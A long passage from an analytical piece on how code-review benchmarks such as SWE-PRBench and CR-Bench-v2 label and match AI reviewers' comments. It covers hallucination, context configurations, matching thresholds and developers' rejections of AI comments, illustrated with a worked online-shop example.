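| Unsure | 22.0% | 41.3% | 43.2% |
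| Hallucination | 47.0% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Liu and colleagues found four recurring reasons for the "unsure" labels. One, which they call "knowledge overreach", is that the comment refers to a function, default setting or other fact not visible in the diff. For example, a model wrote, "I think it would be better to use `getById` here," and the annotators could not tell whether the advice was sound. The other three were that it was unclear which lines the comment meant, that the comment was hard to understand, and that it conflicted with an unclear human comment. The percentages combine all four reasons, so only part of the 41.3% for Llama 3.1 concerns unseen code.

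Some of the uncertainty also came from how little of the code the annotators could see. With access to the repository, they could have looked up the definition of `getById`, but searching would not have clarified a vague comment. Recording the reason for each "unsure" label would help graders identify the cases that more searching could resolve.

The treatment of "unsure" comments has a large effect on the results. A grader can count them as acceptable, leave them out of the calculation, or count them as hallucinations:

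| Treatment of "unsure" comments | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 47.0% | 46.2% | 42.8% |
| Leave them out | 60.3% | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| Count them as hallucinations | 69.0% | 87.5% | 86.0% |

The ranking of the three models also changes. CCT5 has the highest hallucination rate when "unsure" comments are acceptable, but by far the lowest when they are not. It wrote many more comments that were too generic to be wrong, so counting unverifiable statements as hallucinations favours it. Two graders who gave every comment the same label could still disagree about which model is best if they treated "unsure" comments differently.

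All these rates are for old, small models. CCT5 has 220 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other two have 7 or 8 billion. Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost. Some errors were very basic. One comment recommended testing that a value "is a `dict` and not a `dict`", and 14.0% of CCT5's comments were illogical in this way.

Training may also have taught the models to comment on unseen code as if they had read it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on code fragments paired with human comments. The people who wrote those comments could read the rest of the project, but the models saw only the fragments.

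Newer models appear to do much better. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues' annotators checked 143 comments that Atlassian's tool had produced with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5, and labelled 32 (22%) as hallucinated, counting any claim without support in the diff. The closest equivalent in Liu and colleagues' data is the strictest treatment, which gives rates of 69.0% to 87.5%. The two studies used different projects and rules, so the gap is not a clean measure of progress, but it makes the older figures a poor guide to current tools.

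Here is how the four schemes would probably label the comments on the shop's diff:

| Comment | SWE-PRBench | HalluJudge's formula | CRJudgeBench | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative total (seen, true) | CONFIRMED | Not hallucinated | Correct | Not hallucinated |
| Adds the discount (seen, false) | FABRICATED | Hallucinated | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| Basket page (unseen, true) | FABRICATED or CONFIRMED | Hallucinated | Correct | Unsure, unless it matches the human comment |
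| `check_coupon()` (unseen, false) | FABRICATED | Hallucinated | Incorrect | Hallucinated or unsure |

They agree on code the reviewer could see. The last entry is uncertain because an annotator might decide that the visible lines rule out any ignored result, or might allow that `check_coupon()` could be called elsewhere.

### One comment in three contexts

A label that depends on what the reviewer could see can change even when the comment and the code stay the same. This is easy to show with SWE-PRBench because Kumar gives each model the same pull request in three versions. The versions' sizes are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

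| Configuration | What the reviewer receives | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| A | The diff, a short summary of the main changes, and basic details of the pull request | 2,000 tokens |
| B | The same, plus surrounding code and, for some projects, notes on how settings reach the code that uses them | 2,200 tokens |
| C | The same, plus outlines of the project's tests | 2,500 tokens |

Kumar compares configuration A to the email that GitHub sends about a pull request, and C to a programmer's workspace with the whole repository open. The second comparison overstates how much C includes, since 2,500 tokens is only a few pages of text.

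Suppose `total_price()` were longer and converted every price to whole pence in its opening lines, too far above the change to appear in the diff. An AI reviewer comments, "Prices are in whole pence here, so a percentage discount can leave a fraction of a penny." In configuration A, the reviewer could not see the code that the comment describes, so the comment is FABRICATED. In configuration B, the surrounding code would include those opening lines, so the same comment would be PLAUSIBLE, or CONFIRMED if a human reviewer had raised the issue.

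A fabrication rate from one configuration is therefore not directly comparable with a rate from another. Extra context turns some correct guesses into grounded comments, which lowers the rate without any change in what the model writes. (In Kumar's test, all eight models nevertheless scored worse overall with the extra material than without it.)

The configurations also leave out more than their names suggest. The diff section holds at most four files, and Kumar drops a file entirely if it does not fit. Half of the benchmark's pull requests change six files or more, so even the richest configuration omits part of the change in those. A true comment about an omitted file would meet the missing-code test even though the pull request changes that file.

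The extracts from changed files in B and C always come from the version before the pull request. In the shop example, the reviewer would see the old `total_price()`, which takes only a list of items, beside a diff that adds the discount. A reviewer that mistook the extract for the current code could report that the function has no `discount` input. The old code in its context would support that claim, but the claim would be false for the version under review. A judge that relied on the extract could make the same mistake.

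That may be one reason such comments are hard to label. When a second AI judge relabelled a small sample, it agreed with the first on 72.5% of the comments from configuration B, 78.3% from A and 85.4% from C. With only 40 to 46 comments in each group, a few different decisions would remove the gap between A and B. Kumar suggests another explanation, that reviewers who see more of the file write more specific comments, which are harder to classify.

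### Reviewers that can search the repository

Kumar fixes the context in advance, so a grader knows exactly what each model received. Many current AI reviewers instead search the repository as they work, so "context" can mean either the code the reviewer opened or all the code it could have opened.

If "context" means everything the reviewer could have opened, it includes the whole repository. The missing-code test then catches little except comments about code that does not exist, and the comment about the basket page passes even if the reviewer never opened that page. If "context" means only what the reviewer did open, the same comment is grounded if the reviewer searched for the page and read it, and a guess otherwise.

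The difference matters because reviewers with search tools don't always use them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model GLM-4.7 could search the repository of Wave, a terminal program. It commented that the code ignored the return value of `FileCopyCommand`, and added that the author should check this value "if the return value indicates success/failure". Looking up the function would have shown whether it does. Zhang and colleagues marked the comment incorrect and wrote that GLM largely guessed at the surrounding code when it could have examined it. They also found that when a claim depended on many places in the code, Qwen3-Coder often checked one or two and assumed that the rest were similar.

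The same search tools raised the share of comments that matched the reference list far more for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 8.7% with only the diff and the pull request's title and description to 39.9% with the tools, although it also wrote far fewer comments and found fewer of the listed issues. GLM-4.7's share barely moved, from 11.3% to 11.5%. These are not fabrication rates, because an unmatched comment may still be true, but they are a reason not to assume that a reviewer with access to a repository has read it.

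To tell a guess from a finding, a grader needs a record of the review. It should include:

- the exact version of the code that the reviewer searched, and whether the proposed change was already in it
- everything in the reviewer's initial instructions, including any summary of the change
- each search or command in order, with its full result, even if it failed or found nothing
- any point at which the software cut a result short
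- the passages that the reviewer relied on for each comment

Pan and colleagues save a file of each judge's commands and results, and they run each task without internet access so that the judge can't look up the finished pull request. During training, a second model with access to the correct answers guides the judge. Before proposing a verdict, this second model must quote the exact text that supports the verdict and identify the earlier result that contained the text. A grader could ask an AI reviewer to support its comments with quotes and sources in the same way.

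A complete record of what a reviewer opened can show that the reviewer never opened the basket page, but if the reviewer did open it, the record can't show that the comment was based on what was there. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues report that they could not determine from their data how much of the available context a model had used for a given comment.

One of Pan and colleagues' examples shows why the record should include the version of the code and the shortened results. A human reviewer commented "Unused import" on a change to OpenHands, an open-source coding assistant. The comment referred to a line that imports `react-router`, a package for moving between pages of a web application. The judge, a version of Qwen3-Coder, had the repository from before the change and a separate file containing the change.

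The judge printed the file containing the change, but the output was cut off at 8,000 characters, before the relevant part, so the judge concluded that the pull request did not affect the file in question. It then opened the old version of that file and did not find the import that the comment called unused. It searched for "react-router" and again found nothing. It was about to reject the comment on the grounds that the import did not exist.

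The pull request adds the import, but the judge searched the code as it was before the change. Its instructions stated that the change had not been applied and required it to keep evidence from the two versions separate. The model guiding the judge's training proposed reading the part of the pull request that changes this file, where the import appears.

A judge using Kumar's tests could make the same error and label the comment FABRICATED for referring to code that does not exist. The judge could also make the reverse mistake when a pull request deletes a function, because a comment about the deletion will name code that is missing from the new version but present in the old one. A failed search for a name is therefore weak evidence of fabrication until the grader has checked both versions.

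Two versions of the code may not be enough either. The pull requests behind Pan and colleagues' examples contain 13 commits on average. An author may add an import in one commit and remove it in the next, perhaps because a reviewer pointed out that nothing used it. A grader who checks that comment against the final code will find no import, so the grader has to check the commit the reviewer read.

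## How a comment is matched to a human reviewer's comment

SWE-PRBench labels a true comment about visible code CONFIRMED if it makes the same point as a human reviewer's comment, and PLAUSIBLE if it doesn't. A looser rule for what counts as the same point would move comments from PLAUSIBLE to CONFIRMED.

Kumar sets four conditions for CONFIRMED, and a comment has to meet all of them:

1. The comment points out "a specific issue in the code".
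2. At least one human reviewer raised the same underlying problem.
3. Both comments are about the same file, or about the same "functional area" of the program.
4. Acting on either comment would change the code in the same kind of way.

The shop's first engineer wrote, "A discount over 100 gives a negative total." The cap comment meets every condition. Here are some comments that don't:

| Condition | A comment that fails it |
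|---|---|
| Specific issue | "Please double-check the discount logic." |
| Same underlying issue | "The result is not rounded." |
| Same file or functional area | "The shipping calculator also accepts discounts over 100." |
| Same kind of code change | "Rename `discount` to `discount_percent`, so that nobody passes 150 by mistake." |

The last two are debatable. Kumar does not define "functional area", and a judge who treats all of the shop's price calculations as one area could accept the comment about shipping. The fourth condition often requires some guesswork too, because human reviewers don't always propose a fix. The engineer doesn't say whether the code should cap the discount, refuse it with an error message, or return zero when the total is negative.

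### The two matching stages

Kumar pairs each AI comment with at most one human comment, and vice versa. This keeps an AI reviewer from raising its score by repeating a comment that matches a human one.

The first stage uses only pairs that the judge has confirmed. Kumar's program sorts them by a signal that combines how actionable the AI comment is with how similar the two texts are. It accepts the highest-ranked pair, removes both comments so neither can be matched again, and moves down the list.

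In the second stage, the program compares the leftover AI comments, except the fabricated ones, with the leftover human comments. The judge plays no part in this. The program calculates an "affinity" for each pair:

affinity = cosine similarity + 0.15 if both comments are on the same file + a line-proximity term

A small language model, all-mpnet-base-v2, converts each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity between the AI comment's embedding *a* and the human comment's embedding *h* is *a · h* ÷ (|*a*| |*h*|). It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the comments have little in common. The program limits the affinity to between 0 and 1 and discards any pair whose affinity is below 0.30. An AI comment that still has no match becomes PLAUSIBLE, unless the judge has labelled it FABRICATED.

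Kumar doesn't give the size of the line-proximity term. With that term set to zero, the cut-off works like this:

| Location | Cosine similarity | Affinity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | 0.10 | 0.25 | Discarded |
| Same file | 0.15 | 0.30 | Eligible to match |
| Same file | 0.20 | 0.35 | Eligible to match |
| Different files | 0.20 | 0.20 | Discarded |
| Different files | 0.30 | 0.30 | Eligible to match |

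Two comments on the same file can therefore match with a cosine similarity of only 0.15, or less if they are close enough together for the line term to add to their score. This threshold is very low, because comments on the same function tend to share some vocabulary even when they describe different problems.

In the shop's case, the judge confirms the cap comment against the first engineer's comment, and the first stage pairs them. The coupon comment is FABRICATED, so it is left out of the matching. That leaves the AI's rounding comment and the second engineer's warning that the basket page will crash. The basket page isn't part of the pull request, so suppose the engineer attached the warning to the first line of `total_price()`. Both comments are then in the same file, a few lines apart, and both are about calculating a total. If their cosine similarity is 0.20, their affinity is at least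 0.35, and the program pairs them.

But the rounding comment has nothing to do with the crash. If the pair counts as a full match, the AI's precision rises from 33% to 67% and its recall from 50% to 100%, although the AI never mentioned the basket page.

Kumar's paper does not specify whether second-stage pairs count in full, but the evaluation code Kumar released should contain the rule. If they do, the best model's detection rate of about 31% may include some matches as loose as this one. Otherwise, the second stage affects the results much less.

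The second stage has a reasonable purpose, since a judge can miss a match between two differently worded comments, but the evidence for the cut-off is thin. Kumar calibrated it on 30 of the judge's labels, only ten of which were CONFIRMED. No pair below 0.30 that the judge had confirmed also passed a blind human review. This suggests the cut-off rarely discards a real match, but not that the pairs above it are real matches.

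A further problem with using that evidence here is that Kumar's check of the cut-off covered pairs that the judge confirmed, whereas the second stage contains only pairs that the judge did not confirm. The first stage would already have accepted any confirmed pair whose comments were both still free.

### Same symptom, different cause

Suppose the AI reviewer had written, "A basket that contains only a refund, entered as a negative price, gives a negative total." This is true, and the first engineer also warned about a negative total, but one caused by discounts over 100.

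By Kumar's conditions, the two comments should not match, because the underlying issues differ and capping the discount would do nothing about refunds. But returning zero whenever the result is below zero would prevent both negative totals. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of bug-finding by coding agents, the judge treats two findings as duplicates if "a single code fix would resolve both", or if one bug is a subset of the other. Under that rule, whether the two comments match depends on which fix the judge considers.

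Other benchmarks have clearer rules for such cases. The judge in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) requires a finding to match the mechanism of the security flaw, and rejects findings that only point at the same code or describe a neighbouring bug. It would presumably reject the refund comment. By contrast, the judge's prompt in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) counts a comment as a hit if it "identifies or relates to" the known issue, so a comment about another way to get a negative total would probably count.

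Two comments can also describe the same bug when one reports a symptom ("Customers can end up with a negative total") and the other gives its cause ("Nothing limits the discount to 100"). *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026), which covers website testing rather than code review, has a useful rule for such cases. Two reports match if fixing one problem would prevent the other, in either direction, and the causal link is real. This rule would match these two comments but keep the refund comment separate, because refunds could produce negative totals even if discounts were capped.

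SWE-PRBench's second stage can reverse the judge's decision in these cases. If the judge correctly rejects the refund comment and no other AI comment has matched the engineer's, both comments go into the second stage. They are on the same file and both mention negative totals, so their affinity would very likely exceed 0.30 and the program would pair them.

### When comments and issues don't pair off neatly

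An AI reviewer might also combine both engineers' concerns in one comment: "Cap the discount at 100 so that the total can't go negative, and give it a default value, because the basket page calls this function without one." Under one-to-one matching, this comment can match only one of the two human comments, so recall is 50% even though the AI raised both concerns. Recall would have been 100% if the AI had posted them as separate comments.

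The order in which the program accepts pairs can cost a further match. Suppose the AI also posts a second comment that mentions only the negative total, and the judge confirms three pairs:

| AI comment | Human comment | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Combined comment | Negative total | 0.9 |
| Second comment | Negative total | 0.8 |
| Combined comment | Basket page | 0.7 |

The program accepts the first pair because it has the highest signal. This uses up the combined comment and the human comment about the negative total, which rules out the other two pairs. Accepting those two pairs instead would have matched both human comments. An algorithm that maximizes the number of pairs would accept them, but Kumar's greedy method does not.

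The second comment then goes to the next stage, where it may pair with the human comment about the basket page because the two share a file and a few words. Otherwise it becomes PLAUSIBLE, even though the first engineer made the same point. A count of PLAUSIBLE comments can therefore include repeats of human comments as well as new observations.

SWR-Bench, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, compares the AI's review with a list of the changes that the human review led to, rather than with the human comments themselves. A language model extracted the list from each pull request's history, and annotators checked it. The judge splits the AI's review into separate proposed changes, then decides for each listed change whether at least one proposal covers it. Because the matching isn't one-to-one, the combined comment would get credit for both of the engineers' concerns, and a repeated comment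 would neither raise nor lower the score.

This is better suited to measuring recall, but it makes precision harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues define true positives as the known issues that the review covers and false positives as the AI's proposals that cover none. Precision is true positives divided by the sum of true and false positives, so the denominator adds issues to proposals. If two proposals cover the same issue and a third covers nothing, precision is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%, although two of the three proposals matched. If the judge leaves the combined comment whole, it covers two issues, so with one unmatched comment precision is 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67%, although only half of the comments matched.

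An AI comment may also cover only part of an issue. For example, the reference comment might say that a discount must be between 0 and 100, while the AI mentions only the upper limit. CodeReviewBench (Zhang and colleagues) counts a suggestion that caught part of a real problem as a full true positive. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), the judge can award half a true positive. SWE-PRBench has no label for a partial match, so its judge has to accept or reject the whole comment.

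### Comments that fit two labels

Suppose that instead of the cap comment, the AI had written, "Cap `discount_rate` at 100, or the total will go negative," when the variable is named `discount`. The comment raises the first engineer's concern and would lead to the same change, so it meets all four conditions for CONFIRMED. But it invents a variable name, which is enough for FABRICATED, and Kumar doesn't say which label takes precedence.

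The matching stages don't resolve the conflict, because the program starts from the label that the judge has already chosen. If the label is CONFIRMED, the comment can enter the first stage and the invented name has no further effect. If it is FABRICATED, the comment can't match anything. With the rounding and coupon comments unchanged, and assuming that the second stage pairs nothing, the scores are:

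| Label for the `discount_rate` comment | Precision | Recall | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIRMED | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| FABRICATED | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The choice of label for a comment with one wrong name therefore determines whether the AI is counted as finding half of the known issues or none. The same choice arises for the correct guess about the basket page and for comments that add a false aside to a true complaint. Kumar does not report how many comments met the criteria for both labels.

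In some cases, the fourth condition for CONFIRMED removes the conflict. Suppose the comment had been "`check_discount()` lets values over 100 through, so fix its upper limit," and no such function exists. The comment still raises the engineer's concern, but the author can't make the change it recommends and would waste time looking for the function. A judge could reasonably decide that the comment fails the fourth condition, so only FABRICATED applies. The conflict remains for errors that don't affect the fix, which also do the least harm.

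So it seems fairer to check for a match first, as Liu and colleagues' annotators did. The pull request's author would know at once that `discount_rate` means `discount`. *CR-Bench-v2* probably has the same effect in practice. Its judge must label each comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion, or noise. Noise includes incorrect comments, but the prompt reserves that label for comments that seem really annoying or unhelpful.

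Checking for a match first hides some fabrications. A tool that regularly gets names wrong while making good points would have a low fabrication rate. The judge could instead decide separately whether each comment matches a human comment and whether it contains anything false. The `discount_rate` comment would then count towards both recall and the fabrication rate.

### How well judges agree with people about matches

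Despite these hard cases, language-model judges and people mostly agree about whether a review covers a known issue. Zeng and colleagues had three human experts and three language-model judges grade 100 AI reviews. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of graders, human or model.

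For CodeReviewBench, Zhang and colleagues had experts repeat 125 of the judge's matching decisions. The experts agreed with the judge on 85.6% of them (kappa 0.71). The judge was GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, so matching does not seem to need an especially capable one. But the experts worked from the list of developer fixes that the judge had already extracted, so their agreement does not show whether that list was complete.

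Instead of matching comments, a language model can score the quality of each review. Zeng and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 pairs of reviews, with experts choosing the better review in each pair. Under matching, the better review was the one that covered more known issues with fewer false positives. This agreed with the experts' choices at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.62, compared with 0.56 to 0.63 among the experts. Under scoring, the better review was the one with the higher quality score out of 10, and kappa was only 0.31 to 0.45.

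Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, found a similar gap with their benchmark, MCR-Bench. It contains 2,269 tasks from pull requests that went through at least two rounds of review. The references are "defect cards", each describing one known defect and its location, type and severity. The judge decides, yes or no, whether the AI's comment identifies a particular defect.

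Four senior developers labelled a 10% sample of the AI comments for whether they hit the known defects. Zheng and colleagues compared several automatic measures with the developers' labels, using a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

| Method | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no matching by a language model | 0.67–0.73 |
| Quality score from a language model | 0.55–0.60 |
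| Word overlap (BLEU and ROUGE) | 0.21–0.27 |

The ranges for the first two methods cover three judges, and GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest agreement on both.

This comparison favours matching because the developers were recording hits. A quality score measures something else, such as whether a comment is clear and useful, so even an excellent one would agree less well with their labels. The results show that a quality score is a poor substitute for matching, but not that matching is the better guide to a good review. Zeng and colleagues' test is more informative on that point because their experts chose the review they thought was better overall.

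Neither result applies directly to SWE-PRBench's second stage, where the program pairs comments by affinity instead of relying on a judge.

### Why a match does not prove that a comment is true

An AI comment can be CONFIRMED when it repeats a human reviewer's mistake. Suppose an engineer and the AI reviewer both wrote that an empty basket makes `total_price()` crash, when the function actually returns zero. Their comments concern the same issue in the same function and would lead to the same unnecessary fix. Only the first condition might exclude the AI's comment, if the judge takes "a specific issue in the code" to mean a real issue.

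Pan and colleagues found technical errors in 65 (about 8%) of the 829 human comments they kept. Kumar selects pull requests with substantive human comments but describes no check that those comments are correct. A judge that takes the human comment as the right answer may have little reason to examine the code.

References based on what developers changed are somewhat safer. SWR-Bench links its known issues to the commits that resolved them, so someone thought the issues were worth acting on. But developers sometimes act on mistaken comments, especially when the suggested change is harmless.

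A comment can also match a human reviewer's comment but report a defect that has since been resolved. Zheng and colleagues record the state of each defect in every round of review: new, still open, resolved, or reopened. They asked models for the state of each defect the models had correctly identified. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 80% of the time, and Qwen3 Max 44%. The most common mistake, 38% of all mistakes, was to call a resolved defect new.

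The judge in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* has a separate step for this problem. After matching a finding to the known flaw, it checks that the whole chain of causes is still present in the code under review and that no repair or validation breaks it. In the shop's case, the judge would accept the cap comment only after confirming that nothing in the supplied code already rejects discounts over 100.

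Matching by location gives even less assurance. Kumar and colleagues use a program to settle about 70% of their cases before any judge sees them. It accepts a finding if it is in the same file as a known bug, within five lines of it, and of a compatible type, such as "bug" and "logic". It doesn't check what the finding says. If the known bug were the negative total, a comment on the last line of `total_price()` saying "This adds the discount to the subtotal" would count as a true positive, even though that line subtracts the discount.

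## Plausible comments that match no human comment

Kumar labels a comment PLAUSIBLE if it is grounded in code the AI could see, is factually correct, raises a reasonable engineering concern, and matches no human comment.

The rounding comment on the shop's diff meets all of them. If one of the engineers had written "Round this to the nearest penny," the grader would have marked the same AI comment CONFIRMED.

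Kumar's program gives the label to any leftover comment that is not FABRICATED, without checking it against these conditions. "Please double-check the discount logic" would probably get the label, although it is too vague to be correct or incorrect. In practice, the label means that a comment matched no human comment and the judge found nothing false in it.

### The incompleteness argument

Kumar does not count PLAUSIBLE comments as hallucinations because human reviews are not exhaustive. Reviewers have limited time and may read only some of the files, so a comment can be true even if no human reviewer made it. A separate penalty applies when PLAUSIBLE comments make up too much of a review.

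Human reviewers do miss things. *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026) contains 584 pull requests, each traced as the source of a bug that developers later had to fix. All of them were merged, presumably without anyone noticing the bug. An AI comment that pointed it out would have been true and important, but would probably have matched no human comment from the time. Because the benchmark includes only pull requests that introduced bugs, it doesn't show how often reviewers miss something.

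Kumar supposes, based on earlier research, that a second human reviewer might find roughly 50–70% of the known issues, but nobody has tested this on SWE-PRBench. If this is about right, even a competent person would miss 30–50% of the reference comments and would probably make some good points that aren't among them. Zhang and colleagues, writing about AACR-Bench, likewise describe raw pull request comments as noisy and incomplete references.

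The argument does go slightly too far if it treats a missing match as no evidence at all. True comments sometimes match a human comment and false ones rarely do, so the unmatched group contains a higher share of false comments than the AI's output as a whole. Suppose that a share *f* of an AI's comments is false, that each true comment has a chance *c* of matching a human one, and that false comments never match. Then:

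share of unmatched comments that are false = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*))

If 40% of the AI's comments are false, the formula gives:

| Chance that a true comment matches (*c*) | Share of unmatched comments that are false |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 90% | 87% |

A missing match is therefore strong evidence that a comment is false only when the human reviewers wrote down nearly all of the true concerns. Existing benchmarks probably fall well short of that. The best system that Zeng and colleagues tested had a precision of 16.65%. If half of its comments were true, *c*, the share of true comments that match a human comment, would be roughly 33%. An unmatched comment would then be only somewhat more likely to be false than the system's average comment.

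### What else the label covers

Human reviews are incomplete, so an unmatched comment may be true, but that doesn't mean it is true or that anybody would want to read it.

Some PLAUSIBLE comments are claims that nobody has disproved. An AI reviewer might write of the shop's code, "Adding up the prices will be slow for large baskets." The judge has the line of code, but not how large the baskets get or how long a customer would wait. It has no clear reason to call the comment fabricated, so it would probably label it PLAUSIBLE.

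A plausible comment that matches no human comment can turn out to be wrong when the judge sees more of the code. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case in which one of Copilot's AI reviewers warned that an app would crash if it could not find a product. Code in another file handled that case, so Copilot had grounds to discard the warning. A judge that saw only the diff might well have accepted it.

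Repeated comments also inflate the PLAUSIBLE group. An AI that makes the rounding point three times in different words can receive three PLAUSIBLE labels for one observation. Under one-to-one matching, repeats of a comment that matched a human one can also end up in this group.

Other remarks are true but trivial, such as "The name `discount` doesn't make clear that this is a percentage." The requirement for a "reasonable engineering concern" might exclude some of these, but Kumar does not say how much a concern has to matter. Under the incompleteness argument, a human reviewer's silence counts as an oversight, but many reviewers would notice the name and decide it wasn't worth mentioning.

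### What developers do with AI comments

Developers' replies to AI reviewers show how often a true comment is unwelcome. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,073 comments that CodeRabbit made on 239 projects between September 2023 and September 2025, each with a developer's reply. CodeRabbit was the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace in March 2026.

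Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, meaning they changed the code or opened a ticket to deal with the issue later. Another 7.3% started a discussion between people, and developers rejected the remaining 56.3%.

Lin and colleagues sorted the 17,500 rejections into five reasons. They group false, redundant and out-of-scope comments together as "invalid", which makes 58.0% of the rejections. But a comment can be out of scope and still be true, so the table below puts those with the comments that developers simply did not want:

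| Reason for rejection | Comments | Share of rejections | Share of all 31,073 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: the problem does not exist | 7,570 | 43.3% | 24.4% |
| Redundant: somebody has fixed it or is already dealing with it | 822 | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Unwanted: the developer chose this trade-off deliberately | 4,141 | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Unwanted: the developer prefers the code as it is | 3,204 | 18.3% | 10.3% |
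| Unwanted: outside the purpose of the pull request | 1,763 | 10.0% | 5.7% |

By this count, developers rejected more comments for being unwanted (9,108) than for being false. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a new function, and the developer replied that the project was still a prototype and deliberately had none. A benchmark judge could reasonably call that comment PLAUSIBLE, because the function lacked error handling.

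Two other comments show the difference between a nitpick and a hallucinated problem. In the first, CodeRabbit labelled its comment "Nitpick", said that the existing checks were fine, and offered to condense them into a loop. The developer answered that the code was readable as it stood. In the second, CodeRabbit gave a "Critical" warning that a web page would keep requesting questions forever. The developer explained that loading continues only if the server reports another page of questions.

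In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise AI-written code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper describing it, also distinguishes nitpicks, which it describes as small, unhelpful complaints, from problems that the model hallucinated. The difference matters because readers can ignore a nitpick at a glance but must investigate a warning about an endless loop.

SWE-PRBench's labels should separate the two CodeRabbit comments. The nitpick is PLAUSIBLE if the judge considers it reasonable, and the warning is FABRICATED because it describes a bug that doesn't exist. But the developer's answer relied on what the server does, and the changed lines show only that loading depends on a value called `hasNext`. A judge that didn't know how the server sets this value could easily label the warning PLAUSIBLE too.

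The CodeRabbit percentages should be read with some caution. Lin and colleagues started with 332,693 comments and kept only the 9% that received a reply, so the data exclude cases where a developer fixed the problem or ignored the comment without replying. A language model, GPT-5.1, assigned most of the labels, and its instructions told it to label as a rejection any reply that was neither an acceptance nor a discussion with another person. Developers can also be wrong when they call a comment false.

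Developers' replies suggest that removing false comments would still leave many unwanted ones. Excluding the 7,570 comments that developers considered false leaves 23,503. Developers accepted 48% of these and rejected 42% as redundant or unwanted, and the other 10% led to discussions. The 23,503 comments aren't the same as PLAUSIBLE comments, because Lin and colleagues did not compare them with human reviews, and some may have made a point that a human reviewer also made.

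Over the two years, the share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month. Among rejected comments, the share rejected over trade-offs and preferences grew, while the share that were invalid fell. As AI reviewers make fewer mistakes, judging them depends more on whether their true comments are worth posting. Newer tools appear to be more accurate. Pogorelec reports that in GitHub's recent tests, 75% of the comments from Copilot's Balanced setting pointed to real issues, but developers may not have wanted all of those comments.

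### Counting them as false alarms

Graders have four main ways to treat comments that match nothing. Here is how each would affect the score of the shop's AI reviewer:

| Treatment | Effect of the rounding comment | Effect of the coupon comment |
|---|---|---|
| Count every unmatched comment as a false alarm | Lowers precision | Lowers precision |
| Give credit for valid extra comments | Raises the usefulness rate | Lowers the usefulness rate, if the judge notices the fabrication |
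| Add validated findings to the references | Counts as a match, if rounding is on the list | Lowers precision |
| Test only the known issues | None | None, unless it leads to a harmful edit |

Counting plausible comments that match no human comment as false alarms takes the least work, because the judge never has to check a new claim against the code. It also prevents an AI reviewer from improving its score by padding a review with safe remarks.

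However, the score discourages useful comments. If the shop's AI had posted only the cap comment, its precision would be 100%, its recall 50% and its F1 67%. Adding the rounding comment lowers both precision and F1 to 50%. Tuning the tool to maximise F1 would therefore suppress a true comment about customers' bills because two engineers had not thought of it.

Counting unmatched comments as false is more defensible when the reference comments are thorough, because an unmatched comment is then much more likely to be false. It mostly rewards an AI for resembling the human reviewers when the benchmark is built from whatever they happened to write.

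### Giving them credit

*CR-Bench-v2* has only one known bug per pull request, although the code may contain others. An AI that posted five correct comments about five different bugs could therefore have a precision of at most 20%. Its makers instead report two numbers. The first is the known-defect detection rate, the share of pull requests in which at least one comment identifies the known bug. The second is the usefulness rate:

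usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ all comments

A bug hit identifies the known bug, and a valid suggestion makes some other good point. Everything else is noise. If the known bug in the shop's code were the negative total, the cap comment would be a bug hit, the rounding comment would be a valid suggestion, and the coupon comment would be noise. Two of the three comments would be useful, so the usefulness rate would be 67%.

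Crediting extra comments can reveal a difference between models that doesn't show up in their detection rates for known bugs. When GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 each revised their own reviews, they detected almost the same share of known bugs, 33.7% and 33.0%. But GPT-5-mini's usefulness rate was 17 percentage points lower, so a user would have had to read much more noise.

An AI reviewer can have a high usefulness rate and still miss important bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A tool that posted one safe suggestion on each pull request could score 100% without finding any of those bugs.

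A more basic problem is that the judge can't check most comments against the code. Its standard prompt contains a description of the known bug, a list of the files the fix changed, and the AI's comment with its file and line number, but not the diff. The bug description may quote a few lines of code, but those lines concern only the known bug.

In the shop's case, the judge would read a comment saying that the code ignores the result of `check_coupon()`, but could not tell that the function doesn't exist. The comment sounds constructive, and the prompt steers doubtful cases away from "noise". If the judge called it a valid suggestion, the usefulness rate would rise from 67% to 100%. The rate is therefore better evidence that comments sound reasonable than that they are true.

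SWE-PRBench's PLAUSIBLE label is stricter on this point, because a false claim about the code is enough to make a comment FABRICATED. But the label doesn't show whether a true comment was useful. A grader who wants to credit extra comments has to check that they are both true and useful.

### Adding validated findings to the references

A grader can instead make the reference list more complete by collecting findings from several sources, checking them, and adding the valid ones. If someone validates the rounding issue and adds it to the list, the AI's comment becomes a match. By the formula above, the remaining unmatched comments are then more likely to be false.

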